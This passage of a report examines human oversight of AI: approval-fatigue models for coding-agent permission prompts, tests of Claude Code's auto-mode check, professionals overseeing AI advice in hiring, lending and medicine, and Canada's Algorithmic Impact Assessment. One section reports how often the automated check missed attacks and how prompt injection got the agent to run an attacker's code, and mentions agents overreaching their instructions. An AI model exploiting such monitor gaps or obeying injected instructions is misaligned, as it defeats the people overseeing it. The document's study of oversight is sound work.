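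Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns approval fatigue into a mathematical model. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score, and actions above a threshold go to a person. The chance that she judges the action correctly depends on how many she has already reviewed:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *n* − *C*))

*n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Her accuracy then falls to 60% after 45 reviews and to 20% after 65, where it stays. Turan applied this formula to 125 commands, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and varied the threshold.

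| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones run without anyone seeing them, but escalating too many wears the reviewer out before the dangerous ones arrive. The best setting in this case is to escalate roughly two thirds of actions. The share is that high because the guard was bad at recognising danger in such a difficult set.

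Turan acknowledges that the result of this simulation follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is much too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangers at their freshest.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what counts as risky, using a language model to label the 125 commands in three roles with different attitudes to risk. Agreement between the roles was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model called 87 commands safe in the pragmatic role and only 45 in the cautious one. Because no people did the labelling, the result is weak evidence of how much human reviewers would disagree. Still, whether an agent may install a new software package without asking depends on the company's tolerance for risk, and any detection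 rate depends on who decided which commands were dangerous.

Anthropic's figures can replace the assumed curve in a simple illustration. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, 2 of them dangerous, and the dangers are equally likely to come at any point. A reviewer catches 17% of dangers in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that. Prompting her for every action then catches, on average:

2 × (50/200 × 0.17 + 150/200 × 0.05) = 0.16 dangers

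Suppose a filter selects 20 of the 200 actions, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones, or 1.6 on average. The reviewer never gets tired, so she catches 1.6 × 0.17 = 0.27 of them on average. The table also includes two intermediate cases, where the reviewer sees the filter's 20 actions plus some of the others, chosen at random.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangers among them | Average detection rate | Dangers caught |
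|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 17% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 1.67 | 17% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 200 | 2 | 8% | 0.16 |

With more prompts, the number of dangers caught rises slightly, then falls as fatigue outweighs the extra coverage. This is the same shape as in Turan's model, although it depends on detection dropping suddenly at prompt 51, which real attention surely doesn't do. A filter that selects 20 actions for review catches more dangers than prompting on everything only if those 20 include at least 47% of the dangers.

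Selective escalation catches more dangerous commands here with a tenth of the prompts, but both approaches catch very few. With 20 prompts, an average of 0.4 dangerous commands run without a prompt and another 1.33 run because the reviewer approves them. Even a perfect filter would raise the number caught only from 0.27 to 0.34. Most of the potential gain would come from the reviewer recognising more of the dangerous commands she is shown. If she recognised 54% of them, as Yan's participants did when given a short list of plainly described actions, she would catch 0.86.

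### Letting an automated check decide

The filter could instead block actions by itself. In the illustration, it would then stop 1.6 dangers instead of 0.27, but it would also stop about 18 safe actions per session, which few developers would tolerate. This approach is therefore practical only if the false-stop rate is low. At the rates in Anthropic's March article, an automated check would stop 1.66 of the 2 dangers and wrongly block 0.8 of the 198 safe actions. Those rates come from Anthropic's own staff and a small set of dangers, so other users' results may differ, but they are good enough to explain why the company stopped relying on prompts.

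On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. In October Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its other Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way or ask the user, and repeated blocks return the session to manual approval. Users are now asked mostly about actions the check has already flagged as suspicious, so the new default is partly a form of escalation.

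Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode for everything. The August announcement advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The March article describes the check as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" and adds that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. This advice is compatible with a detection rate of 13.6%, because a developer who reviews one change to a live database knows why she is looking at it and hasn't just approved 50 routine commands. Nobody has measured how much better she does, and the advice works only if she recognises beforehand that the change is high-stakes.

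Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. But he points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more concerned about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

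Anthropic commissioned outside tests of auto mode's check. In one by a company called Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the test shows mainly that the models themselves resisted these attacks. In another, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Other findings are less reassuring. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts with auto mode on, and that Anthropic told him it was working as designed. Yan also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach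 when the user's instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Willison's answer is to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Zhong and colleagues propose a less restrictive approach, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, and the user then reviews a list of the files that changed instead of guessing what each command would do. The agent can also inspect the effects of its commands and undo its mistakes. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, so it left them for the user to reject.

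The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because the final review can't undo the theft of a password. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user than the usual arrangement and completed just as many tasks. These tests show that the user would have the chance to reject bad changes at the end, but not how often a real user would notice them.

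## Professionals who oversee AI advice in hiring, lending and medicine

It is often harder to tell whether an AI system recommended the wrong job applicant than whether a coding agent deleted the wrong file. Each recommendation can look reasonable even if the system favours men across hundreds of them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment by the European Commission's research service on whether professionals prevent this kind of discrimination. In the experiment, AI systems gave advice and a person made every decision.

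### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy play the applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four single-digit numbers and solved 61 on average. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108 points.

The researchers used this data to train AI systems that predicted who would solve many sums and who would repay a lot. The "fair" systems used an applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory systems also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers left gender and nationality out of the "fair" systems after a standard method of correcting for bias failed to protect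 both at once. Leaving them out doesn't guarantee fairness, since other characteristics, such as income, can partly stand in for them.

Next, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with a fair AI system and a third with a discriminatory one. Recruiters earned more when the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more when the borrower repaid more. The applicants were real people who got a bonus of a few euros only if someone chose them, so a biased choice cost them money.

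Participants who had an AI system saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, from "− −" to "+ +", and an overall grade. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore tests what professionals do about a bias they know about, not whether they can detect a hidden one.

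### Advice that few people followed

Even when the AI system rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored the advice. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that they would be. They also rated the two systems as about equally fair, despite the warning. Professionals who said they had relied on the AI system were no more likely to have followed its advice.

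The study's researchers diagnose algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an AI system's advice in favour of one's own judgement, rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab's news article on the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow one system as the other, but this could give the impression that they followed both closely.

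| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals working alone chose no better than chance, and having an AI system didn't help them. They would have done better by simply following its recommendations, and best by following those of the discriminatory system, which marked women down. The AI systems' advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants the professionals were judging. But an employer who looked only at performance would have had a reason to prefer the discriminatory system.

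Choosing whom to hire for a five-minute adding task is also unlike ordinary recruitment. The professionals had no CV and hadn't spoken to the applicant, so gender and nationality were the only things they knew that the fair system didn't. Experience in recruitment probably doesn't help much in predicting who adds quickly. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better at the task, and this experiment fits that pattern. The stakes were also low. Recruiters with the discriminatory system earned €6.00 on average, and would have earned about €6.85 if they had always followed it.

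### What happened to discrimination

Without AI, professionals slightly favoured women. The researchers' estimates imply that professionals chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. German professionals also favoured German applicants, while Italian professionals showed no clear preference by nationality.

With the fair system, the advantage for women disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. Professionals chose Italians less often with the discriminatory system, and the drop was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own.

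Gaudeul and colleagues' two accounts agree that the discriminatory system shifted decisions against women, but differ on how much. In the main analysis of their full report, it reduced the advantage for women, much as the fair system did. In their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, it turned that advantage into discrimination against women. The full report also describes a reversal among male professionals and a weaker effect among female ones.

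If the milder account is right, the discriminatory system made the overall result more equal, because its bias towards men offset the professionals' bias towards women. A company that monitored only the share of women hired would have seen an apparent improvement. The same system could worsen discrimination against women where recruiters already prefer men.

The fair system didn't neutralise individual preferences. Before making any choices, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and those who favoured men or Germans were more likely to choose them, whichever system they had. The researchers also tested a more worrying idea, that accurate and unbiased advice might help a prejudiced person to discriminate more consistently. They give the example of a recruiter who hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man:

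| | Man's score | Woman's score | Recruiter hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6 | 7 | – |
| Accurate AI advice | 6 | 7 | The man |
| The recruiter's own rough estimate | 5 | 8 | The woman |

The recruiter's poor judgement happens to give the woman a chance that accurate advice would take away. In the experiment, however, preferences affected choices about as much with AI as without it. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants mostly ignored the advice, so they could hardly have used it to discriminate more precisely.

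### Why professionals followed or overrode the advice

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and asked them to think aloud while choosing between applicants. Most saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems.

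The professionals overrode advice mainly because they thought they could judge an individual case better. One banker described departing from a system's risk assessment after speaking to the customer and judging their credibility. Several doubted that an AI system could rate an interview, which they considered the most human part of the job. They also believed that they considered how an applicant's characteristics fit together, and mistakenly thought the AI system just added them up. The way the display explained each grade encouraged this mistake, but the underlying models could take combinations into account. Gaudeul and colleagues suspect that people may be the ones who just add characteristics up.

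Judging the whole person can also let bias in. One banker reasoned that a German applicant probably had better working conditions and pay than an Italian one. She was considering the applicant's context, as the interviewees thought a good professional should, but she was also judging by nationality. The full report warns that interviews carry a similar risk because they give the interviewer much room for interpretation.

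The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and wanted to find out afterwards whether they had been right. Bankers felt this most strongly, perhaps because they can eventually see whether a loan is repaid. A recruiter rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Without that feedback, neither the recruiter nor the employer can tell whether her overrides improve results.

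The interviews are better evidence of how professionals justify their decisions than of what causes them, because the experiment had already shown that what people said about relying on AI didn't match what they did. The 13 volunteers interviewed also can't represent all 1,411 people in the experiment.

### A bias that no single decision shows

Calculating the detection rate requires classing each item as either right or wrong. This is possible when a system recommends lending a large sum to someone whose income is recorded as zero, because a loan officer can spot the problem and check the file. But if the system favors men over closely matched women slightly too often, she may not be able to call any single recommendation an error, because the fault is in the pattern across many recommendations.

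Suppose a system recommends the man in 55% of pairs where the man and the woman are equally qualified. A recruiter who sees 12 such pairs should expect 6.6 recommendations for men, instead of 6 from an unbiased system. She would see a majority for men about 53% of the time, compared with about 39% for an unbiased system. To have an 80% chance of detecting this bias by the usual statistical standard, she would need about 780 pairs, which would take more than five years at 12 pairs a month.

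Real applicants are rarely equally qualified, so she would also have to allow for differences in education, experience and so on. Gaudeul and colleagues could detect small biases because they pooled more than 5,000 choices in each group and adjusted for the applicants' other characteristics. None of the professionals saw the pooled data, and they couldn't have detected their own biases from 12 choices, since somebody who prefers women 54% of the time picks an average of 6.5 women out of 12.

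In the experiment, each display showed how an applicant's gender had affected the grade, so a professional could have disregarded that effect. This would be harder with many real systems. If a system has learned to favour men through some other characteristic, a similar display could show gender as irrelevant while the bias remained.

Finding a statistical bias requires counting outcomes across many decisions, so reviewing more individual cases is a poor way to do it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend counting outcomes for both the AI system's advice and the final decisions, because people can add biases of their own. They also recommend reviewing overrides. Suppose a system recommends 500 men and 500 women, and recruiters override 60 of the recommendations for men and 100 of those for women. Each override might have a plausible reason, but the difference between override rates of 12% and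 20% would still need explaining.

Overseers can't establish whether decisions are fair by counting outcomes alone. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, points out that an overseer who has to protect job candidates' rights can't simply adopt the provider's statistical measure of fairness, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition. A reviewer also can't tell from a skewed total which decisions to change. Reversing a few close cases until the numbers look balanced would be arbitrary, so the system or the instructions people follow usually have to change instead.

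### Doctors with wrong advice

A diagnosis usually has a right answer that further tests can confirm, so in medicine researchers can plant errors and count how often professionals catch them. The mammogram experiment that the EDPS described is an example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly, by level of experience:

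| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. That error rate might have been expected to make the radiologists suspicious, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of those 12 cases wrong on average. Less experienced radiologists did worse. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but none existed, so the size of the effect may be different with a real product.

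These radiologists accepted bad advice, while the recruiters and bankers ignored good advice. The ten correct suggestions may explain part of the difference, since the Commission's participants never found out whether their AI system gave good advice. The radiologists also had less reason to bring in personal preferences about the people they were assessing. Whatever the cause, an organisation can't tell from a profession's expertise whether its staff will rely on AI too much or too little.

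Doctors can also make too little use of good AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model got a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Doctors may have benefited so little from the model because they didn't always ask it the right question or believe its answer.

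The effect of advice depends on whether it is correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without advice. According to the same review, junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. More training also appeared to protect residents from automation bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases. The study had only about 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

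Even a doctor who suspects an answer is wrong may not find the right one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer, and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second diagnosis was much more likely to stay the same or get worse. Showing them the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. Yet they tended to rate the biased answers neutrally or negatively, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong.

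That result is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. It groups doctors whose diagnosis got worse with doctors whose diagnosis didn't change, and a doctor who keeps her own answer after bad advice hasn't been misled. The estimate is also extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 46 and a confidence interval from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

These experiments compare decisions made with different advice over a limited set of cases. They can't show whether years of working with AI would make doctors worse at reading a scan without it, as Bainbridge's account of lost practice predicts. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same doctors without AI before and after a long period of using it, and rule out changes in their patients or workload as the cause of any decline.

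### When professionals correct the system

Some professionals catch AI errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, general cardiologists used a medical language model called AMIE to help assess patients. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations, and together with the model they produced assessments that had fewer errors and that evaluators preferred.

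In one case, AMIE wrote that a heart scan had shown an abnormality in the muscle of the left ventricle, although the scan report didn't explicitly mention one. A cardiologist could catch this by comparing the response with the report. In other cases, AMIE had assumed the patient's sex. These errors were easier to catch than a wrong suggestion about an ambiguous mammogram, because the doctor had a record that contradicted them or didn't support them. The cardiologists often called the hallucinations mild, and AMIE would correct itself when asked about one. The 6.5% figure includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed.

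A researcher's opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites child-welfare experts who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice as another example of successful oversight. The piece doesn't name the study or explain what information the experts had that the algorithm lacked. This matters because an expert who can read a family's case history has more to check the advice against than one who sees only the algorithm's score.

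The bankers in the Commission's interviews described knowledge that could justify an override. For example, someone who has spoken to a customer may know why his income fell last year, while the system has only the income figure. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on factors that only people can judge, and letting overseers explain their reasons. An employer could ask for a specific fact that was missing from the system's data, such as a new job contract starting in May, because a colleague can check it. A vague reason such as "didn't seem reliable" may conceal a prejudice.

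Such a rule would not catch every bias. A recruiter might look harder for extra facts about applicants she already likes, and every fact she recorded could be true, so the employer would still have to compare overrides across groups. The Commission's experiment did not test this arrangement, and its participants had no extra facts to offer, so the results can't show how well professionals would do with them.

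The researcher in The Parliament Magazine wants randomized trials of human oversight for each high-risk use of AI. The trials would test whether people can benefit from good advice and reject bad advice. Under this proposal, an organisation shouldn't use a system in its current form if people can't prevent its biases. In the researcher's own experiment, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Such trials can be expensive. The Commission needed 1,411 professionals to measure biases of a few percentage points, and few employers have that many recruiters.

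## Canada's impact assessment: a score that decides when a human must decide

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to decide when a system needs a human decision-maker. A department must complete it before putting an automated decision system into service, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines what people have to do under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding policy that took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets government-wide rules on information and technology, maintains both the questionnaire and the directive.

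### Which uses need an assessment

The directive applies to administrative decisions, in which an official uses legal powers in a way that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) include deciding who is eligible for a benefit, who may enter Canada and whether to investigate someone's conduct. Users of the assessment include the federal employment and transportation agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

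According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when there is a human in the loop or an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an officer click "approve" at the end. The directive covers systems that score applicants, recommend an option or match data from other sources, and even those that only present relevant information to the officer. Adding a human changes the answer to one question in the assessment, about whether the automation is full or partial, but the department still has to complete it.

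The mammogram experiment supports this choice, because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists who made every final decision themselves.

### From answers to a score

The assessment has 65 questions about risk, in six groups. Each answer adds points according to the risk it introduces, and the total, called the raw impact score, can reach 169. The maximums below come from the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (May 2026), and the examples come from its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

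| Group | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, risk of fraud |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% | Who built it, whether there is a non-automated fallback |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% | Trade secrets, outputs that are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% | Type of decision, such as immigration or social assistance |
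| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% | Personal information, security classification, number of sources |

The department divides its score by 169 to get a percentage, which sets the impact level. Each level's range is in whole percentages, so the points in this table assume rounding to the nearest whole percent.

| Level | Score | Points | Typical effects of the decision |
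|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–43 | Little or no impact, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | 44–85 | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | 86–127 | High, hard to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | 76–100% | 128–169 | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |

Questions about data carry slightly more weight than questions about what the decision does to people. If a department gave the most serious answer to every impact question, it would get 52 points, or 31%, only enough for Level II. It would need another 34 points from the other groups to reach Level III, and a system that makes harmful decisions using simple rules and little personal data might not score that many. This is partly deliberate, because the Secretariat wants the level to reflect the system's context and data too. But it means "high impact" describes a mixture of harm, sensitive data and technical complexity.

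Another 41 questions ask what the department is doing about the risks. Four concern consultation and are worth up to 10 points. The other 37, on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, are worth up to 67. These points don't offset the risk points one for one. If *R* is the raw impact score and *M* is the mitigation score out of 77, then:

- current score = *R*, if *M* is below 80% of the maximum
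- current score = 0.85 · *R*, if *M* is 80% of the maximum or more

In whole points, the department needs at least 62 to get any deduction, and the deduction is the same for every score from 62 to 77. It can get the full deduction without consulting anyone, because the questions that aren't about consultation are worth 67 points.

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that hasn't looked into a risk may get a lower risk score than one that has. Some questions, including the one on bias in the training data, reduce this problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and asking for an explanation.

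### Where a person has to decide

In the 2023 version of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, decisions at Levels I and II "may be rendered without direct human involvement". At Levels III and IV, "The final decision must be made by a human", and people must also intervene at specific points in the process. The boundary between scores of 50% and 51% therefore separates systems that may decide alone from those that may only help an officer decide.

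During the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed fuller wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Systems at Levels I and II could still make decisions by themselves, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override the results. At Levels III and IV, people would still make the final decision, and would also have to review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". This addition is useful because an officer could otherwise meet the requirement by approving every output unread. The draft didn't require departments to show that the review catches errors.

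The Secretariat amended the directive on 24 June 2025. *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies. The list doesn't mention any change to the boundary between Levels II and III. The May 2026 page confirms that human involvement still increases with the level, but the clause numbers it cites don't match the draft's, so the final text differs from the draft. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canadian rules.

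The government uses levels to keep requirements proportionate to a decision's impact. Canadian administrative law requires more procedural fairness for decisions that matter more to the people affected, and the directive applies this principle to automation. The directive also aims to make decisions more efficient and consistent, which would be difficult if an officer had to make every minor decision. The Secretariat said the new wording for Levels I and II clarifies that people stay involved through quality assurance and overrides even when the system decides.

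Allowing a human to override a decision is a much weaker safeguard than requiring a human to make it, because quality assurance reviewers may not find a wrong refusal until after the applicant has received it.

### How one answer can move the level

Suppose a department wants a system to decide applications for a housing benefit. The department's answers add up to 85 points: 14 for the project, 8 for the system, 7 for the algorithm, 4 for the type of decision, 27 for impact and 25 for data. Most of the points come from the effects on poor tenants' income and from the use of personal information from several sources. The score of 50.3% puts the system just inside Level II, so it may decide by itself.

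One impact question is whether the effects of the decision are reversible. The team chose "likely reversible", because a tenant who is wrongly refused can appeal and get the missing money later. A colleague objects that the tenant may have lost her flat by then, so the team changes the answer to "difficult to reverse". If this adds one point, the system moves to Level III and an officer has to make every final decision.

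The department then finds that it has 61 mitigation points and needs only one more for the deduction.

| Version of the assessment | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Level | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely reversible" | 85 | 61 | 85 (50%) | II | The system |
| "Difficult to reverse" | 86 | 61 | 86 (51%) | III | An officer |
| The same, with one more mitigation point | 86 | 62 | 73.1 (43%) | II | The system |

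These small changes can greatly affect officers' workload. At Level III, reviewing 40,000 applications a year for ten minutes each would take officers about 6,700 hours.

Few real systems will score exactly on a boundary, and any threshold produces odd results close to it. But with the deduction, any raw score from 86 to 100 drops from Level III to Level II, so for these systems the answers to the mitigation questions determine whether a person has to make the decision.

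Two of those questions are whether the department will log overrides and whether it will train people about automation bias. A department could therefore reach 62 points by promising to train its officers to question the system, and then no longer need an officer to make the decisions. There is still a case for the deduction, because better data checks and easier appeals reduce the harm from automated errors, and a department has more reason to invest in them if they earn a deduction. But a data check is a poor substitute for an officer when an applicant's circumstances are unusual, because accurate data can still leave out relevant facts.

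A department first completes the assessment at the start of the design phase, when many of the mitigation questions are about what it will do. It completes the assessment again before launch, when those questions are about what it has done. Carrying out the measures that the directive requires can change the level only if the department completes a new assessment.

### Who checks the score

Departments score their own systems. The questionnaire lists clearing a backlog as one reason for automation, and a team with that goal would probably prefer Level II to Level III. That preference can affect the score even if the team is honest, because reasonable people can disagree about an answer like "likely reversible".

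Peer review is the most direct check, and the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says it is mandatory at Levels II to IV. Under the 2023 rules, a department must consult at least one outside expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, then publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The 2024 draft added the completed assessment to the material the experts examine, which would let them challenge its answers as well as the system.

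Levels II and III both require peer review, so an expert has a chance to notice if the housing system has been assigned the wrong one of these levels. Level I doesn't require it, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I also avoids the review that might have exposed the mistake. Departments choose their own reviewers, who can be contractors they pay. Because the review takes place before launch, it can't establish how carefully officers will check the system's output after they have handled many cases.

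The training rules are also stricter at higher levels. In 2023, the directive required no training at Level I, documentation at Level II, courses at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV. The 2024 draft extended role-specific training to all four levels. This should help officers understand the system, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that knowing about a risk doesn't guarantee closer checking.

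Departments have to post the final assessment on the government's open-data portal, in English and French, before the system goes into service, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. A tenants' group could read the housing assessment and dispute the answer on reversibility, but it would have trouble checking answers about data quality or testing because the department holds the evidence. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the government's public register of AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry out the assessments.

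Comparing scores from different years is risky. The Secretariat counted 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in late 2024, compared with 65 and 41 in 2026, so a score of 48% under the old version may not mean the same under the new one. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that such scores can create risks when people make errors or misread them, especially if the tool lacks documentation and guidance.

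The evidence on whether departments comply is mostly indirect. One goal of the fourth review was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", which suggests the Secretariat wasn't satisfied with what it knew. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for a program, approve each assessment and submit a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary. It has also written a guide to improve the "consistency and quality" of departments' answers, according to its wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. During the consultation in late 2024, the same page still listed guidance on reporting a system's effectiveness as upcoming, more than five years after the directive took effect.

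A signed summary makes a named person accountable, but it is still the department's own account. It would be a stronger test if an independent reviewer rescored a sample of systems in use and counted how many change impact level.

### What the score leaves out

The score mostly measures how much harm an error would do, though some questions, such as those about data quality, also relate to the error rate. No question covers the detection rate, so even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether a department's officers can catch the system's errors.

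Two hypothetical Level III systems each make 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The first copies the rent from an applicant's lease into a form, and an officer can compare the two in seconds. The second predicts whether an applicant will misreport her income next year, and an officer has no document to check the prediction against. If officers catch 80% of the copying errors and 10% of the wrong predictions, 4 errors remain in the first system and 18 in the second. Both departments have followed the rule that a human makes the final decision, but the rule gives the second department little protection.

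One question asks whether the algorithm will be hard to interpret or explain, and a "yes" counts as a risk and raises the score. An opaque system is therefore more likely to need a human decision-maker, even though an officer is less able to judge its output. Requiring an officer may still be right, because she doesn't need to understand the algorithm to notice that an applicant's situation is unusual. But where she has no way to recognise the system's errors, the department would do better to change the system or not use it.

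The Canadian rules address three of the four things a reviewer needs. Explanations and audit trails provide information, training provides competence, and the power to override provides authority. The fourth is time, and the 2025 questionnaire doesn't ask how many cases an officer will handle or how long the officer will have for each. Poland's employment advisers could also formally override their system, but their workloads left them little time to do so.

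It also asks what proportion of clients the system will serve, but not how many people that is. At a 2% error rate, a Level II system that decides 100,000 cases a year makes 2,000 wrong decisions, while a Level III system that decides 500 makes 10. Each error presumably does less harm in the Level II system, but the total harm may well be larger. The Secretariat's guidance mentions volume as a reason to update an assessment more often.

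Under the 2024 draft, departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use the findings to correct problems. These records would be useful evidence of errors, but only of errors that somebody noticed. If the housing system pays a tenant too much and the officer misses it, there is no override, and the tenant is unlikely to complain. None of the questions is about whether the department will plant known errors to find out what its officers miss.

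In its submission *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI safety policy, asks for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The group compares these safeguards to those in nuclear power and aviation. They would be excessive for a routine permit, but for a Level IV system, a safety case could require the department to show that its officers catch the errors it relies on them to catch.

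### An agent that takes many small actions

The questionnaire gives an entire system one level. This suits a tool that makes one recommendation per application better than an agent that handles the application from start to finish. Such an agent might read the lease, look up the applicant's income, write to the landlord, request a missing document, mark the file as incomplete and recommend a refusal.

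The directive covers these steps because it applies to partial and intermediate decisions. But the assessment doesn't sort them by risk, as an escalation scheme would. If the agent is at Level III, an officer has to make the final decision. The officer may see a file stating that the applicant never sent the lease, when the agent had sent the request to an old address. Nothing in the file shows the error, so refusing the incomplete application looks correct. If the agent is at Level II, it may send the letter, close the file and refuse the benefit without anyone checking.

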